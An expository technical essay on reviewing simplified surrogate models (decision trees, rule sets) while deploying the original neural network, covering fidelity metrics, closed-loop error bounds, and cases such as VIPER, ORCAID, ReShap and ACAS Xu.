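# Approving a simplified explanation of a learned policy while deploying the original network

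## What is reviewed, what is deployed, and what a fidelity score allows

A surrogate model is a simple model, usually a decision tree or a set of if-then rules, that imitates the outputs of a more complicated one. Engineers build surrogates for neural networks because a trained network stores what it has learned as many numerical weights, which nobody can read as a procedure. In some designs, reviewers examine the surrogate and approve its behavior, and the operator then deploys the original network. The reviewers' findings apply to the network only to the extent that it behaves like the surrogate. The usual evidence that it does is a single figure, the share of test inputs on which the two agreed.

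This arrangement and similar ones appear in game-playing and pole-balancing controllers, aircraft collision avoidance, vehicle powertrains, intrusion detection, language-model research, recidivism scoring and consumer credit. It grew out of research on rule extraction. In *Rule Extraction*, Zhou (2004) traces that research to an expert system that Gallant built on a neural network at the end of the 1980s. Some extraction methods derive rules from each unit inside the network and combine them. Others use only the network's inputs and outputs.

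In an invented example, a warehouse delivery robot's state consists of its speed, its load, the distance to the nearest obstacle and a few other readings. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, in this case braking, coasting or accelerating. The designers train a neural network in simulation until it delivers parcels quickly and without collisions. They then let the network drive, record tens of thousands of states and the network's action in each, and fit a decision tree to those pairs, limiting its depth so that a person can follow it. On new states, they count how often the tree and the network give the same action. The reviewers receive the tree and the count. They follow the branches, perhaps run a program that checks every leaf, and approve a list of claims, such as "the robot never accelerates with an obstacle nearer than two metres", but the deployed robot runs the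 original network.

In this example, the tree is the surrogate and the network on board the robot is the deployed network. Fidelity is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the two give the same output. It differs from task performance, which is how well either model does its job. The robot operates in a closed loop, where each action changes the next input, so one early difference between the tree and the network can lead the robot to a quite different place. Transfer of approval is the step from "the tree satisfies this claim" to "the network satisfies it". A fidelity score supports that step far better for some claims than for others.

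Designers have good reasons to want both models. A reviewer can read a decision tree as a branching plan, in which each path from the root to a leaf is a rule with conditions in units the reviewer understands. The network may perform better. A tree small enough to read cannot draw every distinction that a network can, and trees are awkward to train by trial and reward because they lack a smooth measure of error that training can reduce in small steps. If the tree performed just as well, the designers could deploy it and would not need to ask whether approval of the tree transfers to the network. The arrangement therefore appeals most where the two models perform differently, which means they must disagree on some inputs.

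### Fidelity against task performance

For years researchers judged extracted rules by a framework that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed in 1995. It has four criteria: fidelity, accuracy, consistency (whether rules from separate training sessions classify alike) and comprehensibility (how many rules there are, with how many conditions each). Zhou showed that fidelity and accuracy conflict. Write N(x) for the network's output on input x, S(x) for the output of the rules and h(x) for the correct answer. Then, over a test set,

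fidelity = 1 − P(S(x) ≠ N(x)), and accuracy = 1 − P(S(x) ≠ h(x)).

When the network gets an example wrong, the rules lose accuracy if they reproduce its answer and lose fidelity if they correct it. If the network is right on 90% of test examples and the rules agree with it on 95%, the same fidelity score is consistent with different accuracies. The rules could be 95% accurate, if every disagreement corrects a network error, or 85% accurate, if every disagreement replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

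Zhou lists several groups who found that extracted rules generalised better than the original network, and he observes that pushing such rules to 100% fidelity would reduce their accuracy to the network's level. He therefore separates two purposes. Rule extraction *using* neural networks aims to produce an accurate, readable model that will replace the network, so fidelity should not count. Rule extraction *for* neural networks aims to help people understand a network that stays in service, so accuracy should not count. Rules more accurate than the network are unwelcome in the second case because they do not show how the network works.

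Reviewing a tree and deploying the network is a case of extraction for neural networks, so the tree should reproduce the network's mistakes. If the robot's network speeds up towards glass doors and the tree brakes for them, the reviewers approve braking that will never happen. A team that chooses among candidate trees by how well each one drives will tend to choose the one that brakes. This conflict between matching the network and driving well shrinks as the network improves, and disappears if the network is never wrong. Bewley (2020) remarks in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* that there would then be much less reason to explain the network.

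Bewley extended the argument from classifiers to agents, systems that act repeatedly in an environment. There is usually no list of an agent's correct actions against which to score a tree, so the nearest thing to accuracy is expected value, the average total reward that a policy collects. Expected value is a poor guide to fidelity. If the network is a bad policy, a tree that collects high reward must differ from it a great deal. Two policies can also earn the same total by entirely different behaviour, as when one robot creeps through every aisle and another races and stops hard. High fidelity does not guarantee high reward either, and the experiments he reviews, on game-playing and driving agents, include cases in which the two measures diverged. He advises deciding whether a surrogate is meant to replace the network, in which case it should do the task well, or to explain it. A surrogate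 meant to explain should be an instrument for studying the network, with its uncertain regions marked, and should not be graded on how well it performs the task itself.

A surrogate with a high fidelity score can lose a network's advantage in simple prediction problems too. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) compares three models on a medical-insurance dataset: a small neural network trained to predict costs, a linear model trained on the same data, and a linear surrogate trained to reproduce the network's predictions. It measures fit by R², the share of variation that a model accounts for, where 1 is perfect. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92. Against the true costs, the network scored 0.87, the plain linear model 0.78 and the surrogate only 0.67. The surrogate therefore lost the network's entire advantage and predicted costs less accurately than the plain linear model.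 The network's lead over the plain linear model was nine points of variation, and the surrogate left eight per cent of the variation in the network's predictions unexplained, which is enough to contain most of that lead.

Eshbaugh's second test used California house prices, with both models trained only on homes in the middle 80% of the income range. Within that range, the linear surrogate matched the network's predictions with an R² of about 0.65. In the lowest tenth of incomes, R² fell to 0.29. In the highest tenth, it stayed at about 0.65, but the surrogate predicted prices better than the network there, after predicting them clearly worse in the middle range. A reviewer looking only at the fidelity score would have missed this reversal.

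These networks are small and their surrogates are linear, and a decision tree might follow its network more closely. The insurance result also follows partly from the setup, because only one of the two linear models was trained on the true costs. For classifiers and discrete actions, an agreement rate supports a stronger conclusion than R² does. Two classifiers that agree on 99% of a set of inputs can differ in accuracy on that set by at most one percentage point, because only the inputs where they disagree can change the accuracy. This guarantee applies to the distribution on which the classifiers were compared, and for an agent that could be any of several distributions.

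### Which states to compare on

Bewley distinguishes three sets of states on which to measure an agent's fidelity. The default is the set the network visits when in control. For the robot, this means logging the network's own deliveries and counting how often the tree would have acted differently. A score on these states describes the deployed network's ordinary operation.

Another choice is the set of states that the surrogate visits when it is in control. These differ from the network's states because each action affects which states come next. If the tree takes corners a little wider, it spends time in positions that the network seldom or never reaches. Those positions matter to a designer who wants a tree that can drive, since the tree will have to handle them. They matter less to someone approving the network, and Bewley doubts analyses that prove properties of a tree fitted on its own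 states and then attribute those properties to the network.

The remaining option is to select states for their importance, such as close approaches, sensor faults and heavy loads on a slope. These may be so rare in ordinary driving that a tree could be wrong about all of them and still score above 99%. However, a score on selected states does not measure how often the tree would be wrong in use.

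All three numbers can properly be called fidelity, and they can differ for the same tree and the same network. A report of "99% fidelity" is therefore incomplete without the distribution. Below, we take the figure at face value, write e for the disagreement rate (one minus fidelity, so 99% fidelity means e = 1%), and work out how much of a reviewer's claim still holds.

### Rules about single states

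Suppose the reviewers have shown that the tree never breaks a rule of the form "in a state like this, never take that action". Wherever the network breaks the rule, its action differs from the tree's. The two differ on a share e of the test distribution, so the network breaks the rule on at most that share. If the tree breaks the rule on a share b, the limit becomes b + e.

This guarantee may be enough for mild rules. With e = 1%, the robot accelerates near an obstacle in at most one state in a hundred. But that rate also counts the many states in empty aisles, where the rule doesn't apply. If close-range states make up 2% of the test distribution, all the disagreements could lie among them, and the network could break the rule in half of them. If close-range states make up 1% or less, the network could break the rule in all of them.

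The same reasoning applies when the surroundings change. If no state is more than c times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one, then neither is any set of states, including the disagreements, so the network breaks the rule on at most c × e of the new distribution. For example, if a warehouse gets busier and no state becomes more than five times as common, the limit rises from 1% to 5%. At c = 100 the limit is 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Restricting attention to close-range states, as in the last paragraph, is the case c = 50.

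Some states, such as a wet floor, a glass door or a pallet jack with a reflective strip, were absent from the test. No value of c exists for these off-distribution inputs, because their frequency in the test is zero and any multiple of zero is still zero. The fidelity score therefore sets no limit on violations there. The low-income homes in Eshbaugh's test were inputs of this kind, and nothing in the middle-range score indicated the drop.

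### Whole runs in a closed loop

Reviewers also make claims about complete runs, for instance that the robot finishes a 200-step delivery without a collision. Suppose the tree controls one copy of the warehouse and the network controls another. Both copies start in the same state and undergo the same random events, so the same worker steps out of the same aisle at the same moment. Suppose also that both policies are deterministic, so each always gives the same action in the same state. The two copies then stay identical until the first step where the tree and the network give different actions in the same state.

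The chance that the tree and the network disagree at least once in a run of T steps is at most the sum of the chances at each step. That sum is T × e, where e is the average disagreement rate over the states of the run. If a property fails in a share p of the tree's runs, it fails in at most a share p + T × e of the network's.

The argument holds whichever policy supplies the states. The tree and the network pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree during a run is the same whichever one is followed. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves this symmetry in general, including for policies that choose actions at random. The average disagreement per step can still differ between the tree's states and the network's, because the runs can pass through different states after the first disagreement. Both averages give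 a valid upper limit on the chance of disagreement, so the smaller one applies. An average over hand-picked states does not give a valid limit.

With e = 1% and T = 200, the limit is 2. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, a tree with 99% fidelity could still disagree with the network at least once in every delivery. The share of runs with a disagreement depends on how the disagreements are distributed. If they fill a few runs completely and the rest have none, only 1% of runs are affected. If each step were an independent draw, 0.99 to the power 200, or about 13%, of runs would have no disagreement, and 87% would have at least one. The possibilities for a 200-step task are as follows.

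| Disagreement rate per step | Fewest runs that can part | Runs that part if disagreements are independent | Limit T × e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 87% | 200% (no limit) |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 18% | 20% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.98% | 2% |
| 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.995% | 1% |

To bring the limit down to 1% of runs takes a fidelity of 99.995%, or one disagreement in 20,000 steps.

The tree and the network can diverge without harm, as when the tree goes left around a pillar, the network goes right, and both arrive on time. Foster and colleagues show that the gap in expected total reward is at most R times the probability that the two diverge, where R is the width of the range within which a run's total reward can lie. If the robot can earn from 0 to 200 points per delivery, and the tree and network diverge in 1% of deliveries, their average rewards differ by at most two points.

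When the chance of parting is known only to be below T × e, an older and more pessimistic formula applies. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, study a learner that imitates an expert, as the tree imitates the network. If the learner errs at rate e on the expert's states, and each step costs between 0 and 1, the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T² × e. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to part, the other from the number of steps that may then go wrong. Ross and colleagues stress that growth with the square of T does occur, citing an example of Kääriäinen's in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. If the model errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous item, it makes two errors on average over 200 steps. When it runs on its own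 outputs, it makes about 76 by the formula they give, because after one error its predictions stay wrong until another error happens to correct them.

A tighter bound is available when mistakes are recoverable. Let u be the most that a single departure from the expert's action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that a learner with error rate e on the states it visits itself incurs at most u × T × e more cost than the expert. The theorem holds for any pair of policies, so a reviewer can treat the network as the learner and the tree as the expert. The network's average cost then exceeds the tree's by at most u × T × e, where e is measured on the states the network visits. With u = 3, e = 1% and T = 200, the excess is at most 6 out of a possible 200, which is useful even though the limit on parting was uninformative. However,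 u depends on how well the tree would recover from states the network reaches, and a reviewer who only ran the tree on its own has not measured that. The bound also applies only to average cost, so it does not rule out a rare collision.

All of this assumes that "the same action" means exactly the same. Steering angles and motor torques are continuous, so a fidelity score for them has to count two outputs as equal when they lie within some tolerance. Differences below the tolerance can still build up from step to step, so two runs may drift apart while the recorded disagreement rate is zero. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), a theoretical paper on continuous control, adds that closely matching an expert on the expert's own runs guarantees agreement only near those runs. If the system is not stable by itself, large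 errors at a few steps can make the closed loop unstable, however accurate the imitation is on the expert's states afterwards.

For discrete actions, designers can avoid multiplying by T if they count runs instead of steps. They let the network make complete deliveries, compute the tree's action at every step, and record whether each run contained any disagreement. If the tree and network disagree in more than 1% of runs, the chance that n independent runs show no disagreement is below 0.99 to the power n, which drops under 5% at n = 299. About 300 runs without a disagreement therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the two disagree in at most 1% of runs. For the robot, 300 runs contain 60,000 decisions. If one run contains a disagreement, the requirement rises to roughly 475 runs. Treating the 60,000 steps as separate trials would overstate the evidence, since neighbouring steps in a run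 resemble each other. Foster and colleagues make the same point about learning from runs, where longer runs do not in general reduce the error. The 300 runs must also start from the conditions that the robot will meet in service, or the 1% bound will not apply there.

### Claims about every state

The strongest claims in a review tend to have the form "in no state does the robot accelerate with an obstacle nearer than two metres". Such claims can be checked for a tree, because it has finitely many leaves and a reviewer or a program can examine each one. A fidelity score does not support the same claims about the network. If e is above zero, the tree and the network differ in at least one state, and one state is enough to make the claim false for the network, even if the proof about the tree is correct.

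A higher fidelity score still does not show that a claim about every state holds for the network. If the two models agree on a million independent test states, the disagreement rate e is below about 0.0003% with 95% confidence, but it may not be zero. If the robot's input consisted of ten readings with ten levels each, there would be ten billion states, and a rate of 0.0003% would allow disagreement in 30,000 of them if all were equally likely. Real sensor readings have more levels than that. Even a rate of exactly zero would cover only the states that the test distribution can produce. Establishing the claim for the network requires either comparing the two models on every possible input, which is feasible only when there are few inputs, or proving something about the network itself.

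## Decision trees extracted from Pong and cart-pole networks

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method that turns a trained game-playing or control network into a decision tree. Bastani and colleagues wanted controllers that a program could prove safe, and trees are much easier to check than networks. But trees are hard to train from scratch. In cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright, an earlier method that trained trees by trial and reward reached only 104.3 of a possible 200 points after 200,000 practice runs. VIPER instead starts with a trained network and has the tree imitate it. Later work on extraction, including the 2026 methods described below, cites VIPER.

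### How VIPER fits a tree

In the first round, the network plays, and VIPER fits a tree to the recorded pairs of states and actions. In the second round, the tree plays. Its mistakes take it to states that the network seldom or never reaches, and VIPER runs the network on each of these states to get the network's action. VIPER adds the new pairs to the earlier ones, fits a new tree to all of them, and lets that tree play the next round. After the last round, it keeps the tree that does best in cross-validation. This cycle comes from DAgger, an imitation learning algorithm by Ross and colleagues.

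What VIPER adds is a weight for each state. Many trained networks estimate Q(s, a), the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and then behaves as the network would. Write V(s) for the same estimate when the first action is also the network's own. The weight is then

weight(s) = V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a,

which is the reward that the worst possible action would throw away. Before fitting each tree, VIPER draws a fresh sample from the pool and picks states in proportion to their weights. In Pong, a state in which the ball is about to pass the paddle would appear often, and one in which the ball is far away and any movement leaves time to recover would appear rarely. Some networks output only action probabilities, and for these Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability in place of Q.

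The weights improve on Ross and colleagues' bound from the previous section, which limits the reward lost through imitation to u × T × e. There, u is the most that a single wrong action can lose in any state. In cart-pole it grows with the length of the run, because dropping the pole forfeits all the reward still to come. Bastani and colleagues prove a bound of T × ε plus a small remainder, where ε is the average weight over all states, counting the weight as zero wherever the imitator is correct. Suppose a run has 200 steps and the imitator errs in 1% of states. If the worst action in those states loses 2 points, ε is 0.02 and the bound is 4 points, plus the remainder. The older formula, with u = 200 because some other state is critical, gives 400 wherever the errors fall. The newer proof requires a training error that is convex, and so has no false minima. Tree fitting doesn't meet that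 condition, so for trees the weighting is a heuristic. The bound also limits only how much worse the imitator can be than the network, whereas a reviewer who has approved the imitator needs a limit on how much worse the network can be than the imitator.

An example in the same paper shows how poorly the disagreement rate can predict reward. With numbers filled in, a player starts in the middle of a row of squares numbered −9 to 9 and has 30 moves. A prize of 30 points lies below square −8, and a prize of 29.5 points lies on square 9. The best policy, which stands in for the network, walks left to square −8 and steps down. A policy that always moves left walks past the prize and earns nothing, though it disagrees with the network on only one of the ten squares it visits. A policy that always moves right disagrees on nine of its ten squares and earns 29.5 points. If the row and the number of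 moves T grow together, the left-moving policy's disagreement rate falls in proportion to 1/T, so its fidelity approaches 100% while its reward stays at zero. Reward lost per move ranks the right-moving policy higher, since it loses about 0.017 points per move and the left-moving policy loses 1.

Bastani and colleagues use this example to argue for weighting mistakes by how much reward they lose, which makes sense if the tree itself will be deployed. For someone approving the network, the right-moving policy would be a very poor surrogate. Although it earns 98% of the network's reward, a reviewer who studied it would expect the network to go right when the network goes left.

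The weights depend on the reward, so a state gets little weight when no action there would reduce the reward much. A reviewer may care about things that the reward leaves out. If the warehouse robot's reward covered only deliveries and collisions, driving fast past an empty doorway might not reduce it, and VIPER would put little weight on matching the network there. A rule such as "slow down at doorways" could then be true of the tree but not of the network without affecting the training score.

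### Scores, proofs and checking times

Bastani and colleagues extracted trees for four main tasks. Half-cheetah is a simulated two-legged runner, and toy Pong is a simplified game described below.

| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's score | Network's score | What they checked on the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | Robustness at five states |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | The tree never loses |
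| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for ten steps |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing |

The first three scores are the highest possible. The half-cheetah tree reached about 96% of its network's score, but its nearly 4,900 leaves make it impossible for a reviewer to read as a plan. The cart-pole tree has one question and two answers, push left or push right. All the scores measure reward, and the paper doesn't report how often any tree agreed with its network.

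Weighting made the trees much smaller. Unweighted DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly, while VIPER, which uses weighting, needed 769. For a score of 20, DAgger needed 3,459 nodes and VIPER needed 127. Even the 769-node tree has 385 leaves, too many for a person to hold in mind, though a program can check it easily.

The Atari Pong network takes screen images as input, while the tree extracted from it takes a few numbers for the position and motion of the ball and the paddle. A change to the image that left those numbers the same, such as a different background, could not affect the tree but might affect the network, so a proof about the tree would not cover the network's response to that change.

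Bastani and colleagues checked this tree for local robustness. A policy is robust to a distance ε at a given state if its action stays the same whenever every input changes by at most ε. For a tree, a program can find the distance to the nearest state that leads to each leaf with a different action, then report the smallest distance. This took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five random states, and the reported distances ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. They also ran Reluplex, a program for proving properties of neural networks, on the network at the same five states. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The tree's distances were precise to within 0.00001, compared with 0.1 for the network's.

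These times show how much easier a tree is to check, but Reluplex ran on a separate network, trained by another method on numerical inputs. Nobody computed the robustness of the image-based network from which the tree was extracted, so there is no figure to show whether the tree's distances also apply to that network.

The cart-pole proof is also narrow in scope. The solver showed in 1.5 seconds that, under a linear approximation of the physics, the pole stays up from any start close to upright for the first ten steps of a run that can last 200.

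### The losing state in toy Pong

The strongest claim Bastani and colleagues checked is that a controller never loses at toy Pong. A ball bounces without friction around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the controller moves a paddle 8 units long across the bottom. The game ends if the paddle misses the ball. Five numbers describe the state, and the paddle can move left, right or stay still. Bastani and colleagues trained a network that lasted the maximum of 250 steps in each of 50 test games. VIPER extracted a 31-node tree from the network, and the tree also played perfectly.

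A proof that the tree never loses must cover every starting state in the upper half of the screen. The ball's vertical speed never falls below one unit per step, so a ball that starts there must return within 40 steps unless the paddle misses it. The tree takes the same action for every state in a leaf, so within each leaf the next state is a linear function of the current one. The claim can therefore be written as a large set of linear inequalities, and Z3, a general-purpose solver, can determine whether any starting state violates it.

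Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and can miss it. Fifty perfect games had not revealed this. A controller that loses 5% of its games will still win 50 in a row about 8% of the time, so a perfect record over 50 games is weak evidence that a controller works from every state.

The network did not lose from the state that Z3 found, so the fault arose when the network was copied into a tree. A reviewer can rule out a false alarm of this kind by running the network from that state. The opposite error is harder to detect. If the network loses from a state in which the tree wins, searching the tree will not reveal the problem, because the tree has no fault there. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "we have no way of knowing if other counterexamples exist for that controller", meaning the network.

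They then tried two alternative repairs. The first added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the region where the tree had gone wrong. The second lengthened the paddle by one unit. After each repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. Neither proof extends to the network. The first repair changed only the tree, by hand, and nobody checked whether the network takes the same new action. The second changed the game. A longer paddle cannot hurt the network, since it catches every ball that the shorter one would have caught from the same position, but it is unknown whether it removes all of the network's losing states.

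The repaired tree provably never loses at toy Pong, but the proof does not cover the network, which may act differently from the tree in some states. An operator who deployed the network would know only that it had played 50 perfect games and that one particular starting state is harmless.

### Whether the paper proves anything about a network

Bewley had VIPER in mind when he questioned proofs about trees fitted on states the trees themselves visited. He says Bastani and colleagues analyze the tree to "prove stability and robustness properties of the black box itself".

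The text does not support this description. Bastani and colleagues aimed to learn policies that are easy to verify, and in their abstract they attribute each of the three proven properties to a decision tree. In the footnote on toy Pong, they distinguish the tree's fault from the network's behavior and make no claim about the network's safety. They present the tree as the controller and the network as a means of training it. In Zhou's terms, this is extraction using a network, where fidelity is irrelevant.

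The stability result is the clearest evidence. A controller is stable if the system settles at its goal from any start close enough to it. Bastani and colleagues first tried to verify stability for a tree copied from a cart-pole network. The tree and the network both had perfect scores, which require only that the pole stay above a certain height, but neither was stable. The researchers then trained a second tree to imitate a classical controller that computes its pushes from a model of the cart, and proved that this tree was stable. It also has three nodes, but each leaf has a linear formula instead of a fixed push. The proof does not apply to a neural network, since the second tree was not copied from one, and the only network in the experiment was unstable.

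Bewley also credits the paper with showing that training on the tree's own states yields more reward than training on the network's states. But the paper's main comparison is between VIPER and plain DAgger, which both train on the tree's states and differ in their weighting.

His objection still holds against any reviewer who uses a VIPER tree to approve a network. For Atari Pong, VIPER ran 80 rounds of ten games each. The network played the first ten games and successive trees played the other 790, so most of the pool comes from states that trees reached. The weighting then skews the sample further towards states where the choice of action has more effect on the reward.

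### Trees that copy well and play badly

A designer could avoid this mismatch by training the tree only on states that the network visits. Bewley describes two experiments of this kind. In the first, Coppens and colleagues (2019) copied a network that plays a Mario game into a soft decision tree, in which each branch is a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. As the tree grew, its reward levelled off about 30% below the network's. Adding a seventh level doubled the tree's size but brought no improvement. Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) note in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* that a soft tree also still passes each input through several layers of arithmetic, which limits what a reader can learn from the tree.

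The second experiment, by Bewley and colleagues, used ordinary decision trees and several car-driving policies. The largest trees agreed with the driving policy on more than 99.9% of unseen test states, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. The test states came from the policy's own driving, so the score did not measure agreement in the states a tree reaches after its first mistake. The largest trees may have fitted fine details of the policy's usual routes that did not help elsewhere, but Bewley and colleagues do not test this explanation. They conclude only that agreement with the policy does not correspond to crash avoidance.

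The crashes are irrelevant to approving the network. The largest tree's crashes could come from the 0.1% of states where it differs from the network, or from unfamiliar states that the network would never have entered, so the network might still drive well. Measuring the network's crash rate requires runs in which the network drives.

### ORCAID and continuous actions

More recent methods produce the same pattern on harder tasks. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from networks whose actions are continuous quantities such as forces and torques. It splits the states by weighted sums of several inputs, whereas an ordinary tree compares one input at a time with a threshold. It then fits a linear formula for the action in each region and merges neighboring regions that one formula can cover.

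To build its training set, ORCAID clusters the states that the network visits and samples new points around the cluster centers with random noise. It then lets the surrogate act, as in DAgger, and adds states where the surrogate's action is far from the network's. The training set thus mixes states that the network visits, states close to them, and states that the surrogate reached by mistake.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measure fidelity for these continuous actions by the mean squared error between the surrogate's actions and the network's on test data. They compare ORCAID with ordinary decision trees and two older rule-learning methods, Cubist and RuleFit, on nine control tasks. The results below are for Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, and a cart that balances two linked poles. Errors are in thousandths, and rewards are percentages of the network's reward.

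| Surrogate | Hopper, error | Hopper, reward | Double pendulum, error | Double pendulum, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCAID | 51 | 89% | 12 | 103% |
| Cubist | 46 | 86% | 12 | 69% |
| Decision tree | 56 | 17% | 42 | 5% |
| RuleFit | 77 | 85% | 43 | 7% |

On Hopper, the decision tree copied the network more closely than RuleFit did but received only a fifth of RuleFit's reward. On the double pendulum, ORCAID and Cubist had the same error but very different rewards, although Cubist's reward varied a great deal from one trained model to the next. On a third task, with a single pole, a Cubist model with one rule received 101% of the network's reward. Adding a second rule reduced the error from 17 to 12, but the reward fell to 63% of the network's. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues attribute such mismatches between error and reward to small deviations that build up over a run.

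A mean squared error supports only weak claims about single states. The share of test states on which the two actions differ by more than d is at most the error divided by d². On the double pendulum, where the action is a single force, ORCAID's error of 0.012 means the forces differ by more than 0.5 in at most 4.8% of test states. For a difference of 0.2 the limit is 30%, and for 0.1 it exceeds 100%, which makes it uninformative. A reviewer who approved the rule "the force never exceeds this value" would need to leave a wide margin, and would still have no guarantee for the states where the difference is larger than that margin.

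One experiment by Lopez-Miguel and colleagues does test the networks themselves. Many control tasks are symmetrical, so if an action is sensible in one situation, its mirror image should be sensible in the mirrored situation. The researchers took rules from a surrogate, reflected the conditions under which they apply, and let each reflected rule override the network wherever those conditions held. If the reward rose by a statistically significant amount, the network had been acting poorly there. For Swimmer, a jointed swimming robot, ORCAID's rules exposed a weakness in 61% of trials, with gains of up to 4.2%. The surrogate does not have to be a faithful copy, because it is used only to choose which situations to test, and the evidence comes from running the network itself.

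Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also claim that ORCAID's rules are easier to interpret than the alternatives. They base this claim on model size and on ratings by six language models, and leave a study with human readers for later.

### ReShap and its study of human readers

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, ran a study with people. Their method trains a network, records 1,000 games, and fits three kinds of surrogate to the states the network visited and the actions it took. The surrogates are a decision tree, a logistic regression (which computes a score for each action and picks the highest) and a linear regression that predicts the action's number and rounds the result. The method also calculates how much each input contributed to each decision, but does not use those figures to fit the surrogates. They measure fidelity as a simple agreement rate.

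In the Atari game MsPacman, the decision trees extracted from two of the three networks matched the networks' reward almost exactly. In RoadRunner, also an Atari game, two of the three trees earned 98.9% and 102.7% of their networks' reward. The third network in each game took a single action throughout its recorded games. In MsPacman it chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states, so the extracted tree is a single leaf, "always action 8". Qian and colleagues rightly set these cases aside as uninformative, because the tree's perfect fidelity doesn't show whether the network would choose another action in a state outside the recordings.

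Results were more mixed on LunarLander, where a spacecraft must land gently between two flags. The table gives each surrogate's reward as a percentage of its network's reward, for networks trained by three standard algorithms.

| Network's training algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
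| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

The decision tree chose the same action as the DQN network in 78.0% of states, and the logistic regression did so in 73.0%. Yet the tree earned less than half of the network's reward, while the logistic regression earned almost twice as much as the network. Qian and colleagues conclude that reward should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one, which is reasonable for choosing a surrogate to fly the lander. If the network is going to fly it, showing a reviewer the logistic regression is more dangerous than showing the tree, because the regression lands better than the network and chooses a different action in more than a quarter of states.

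The paper's fidelity and reward scores are for the full trees, but the printed trees that people can read have only three levels. The printed trees simplify the full trees, which already simplify the network, and the scores do not measure how well these smaller trees match the network. In the Atari games, the tree tests 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. A typical test is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, and nobody has worked out what feature 13 represents.

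Qian and colleagues gave 50 participants a MsPacman tree and asked them four questions about which action it would choose in given game states. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree's output. Participants then rated how far they trusted the tree. The study therefore tested understanding of the tree, and neither the answers nor the ratings show whether anyone understood the network. It is also unclear how participants could have followed the tree from the top, because the printed version first tests feature 13, while the four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12.

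To test whether participants understood the network, the experimenters would have had to compare their answers with the network's actions and include states in which the tree and the network differ. A participant who followed the full LunarLander tree for the DQN network perfectly would predict that network's action 78% of the time and be confidently wrong the other 22%.

Mern and colleagues take a different approach to the same problem, for settings where a person approves actions before a system takes them. They simulate the network many times from the current situation and summarize the runs as a tree of possible future actions, with a probability for each branch. In operation, the system takes whichever action the network rates highest among those the tree allows at that point. The person who approved the tree can then count on the actions following one of its branches, even if the unconstrained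 network would have departed from it.

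## Collision avoidance for drones, where networks replaced a lookup table

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for drones. Once a second, it advises the drone either to carry on or to turn away from another aircraft. Its designers worked out the advice in advance by modelling encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to each possible next state with a certain probability and bad outcomes such as collisions have a cost. They solved the model by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of an encounter to find the action with the lowest expected cost at every earlier point. The resulting lookup table holds the expected cost of every advisory in every state, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest cost.

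A state consists of the previous advisory and six numbers: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of the two aircraft, and the time τ until they lose vertical separation. The five possible advisories are clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left and weak right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right turns at 3 degrees per second. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes one table for each previous advisory. Each of the five tables covers nearly 90 million states and takes up 944 MB. For comparison, a recent flight management computer cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) has 512 MB of memory.

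Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table. According to *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced the verification program of that name, 45 networks needing less than 3 MB in total could replace an early table of over 2 GB. There is one network for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ, and each network has six hidden layers of 50 units.

In ACAS Xu, the networks copy a lookup table, whereas in the game and pole-balancing cases a tree copied the network. The question about approval is the same, because engineers have simulated and checked the table and written it into a standard, but the networks would make the decisions in flight. Nobody can read all 450 million entries in the table, but a reviewer can look up any one of them and a program can check them all. The networks discussed below are research prototypes. Meng and Lopez, of GE Global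 Research, say such networks are being explored for small aircraft with little storage.

### How closely the networks follow the table

Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks, one for each table, with the table at every grid state in two sets. The networks matched the table in 92.3% to 98.5% of states where its advisory is clear of conflict, but in 57.4% to 70.0% of states where it requires a turn.

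A single fidelity score would hide this difference because most states need no turn. One of the networks agreed with the table in 97.8% of clear-of-conflict states but in only 57.4% of states that need a turn. If 95% of the states compared were clear of conflict, its overall fidelity would still be about 96%.

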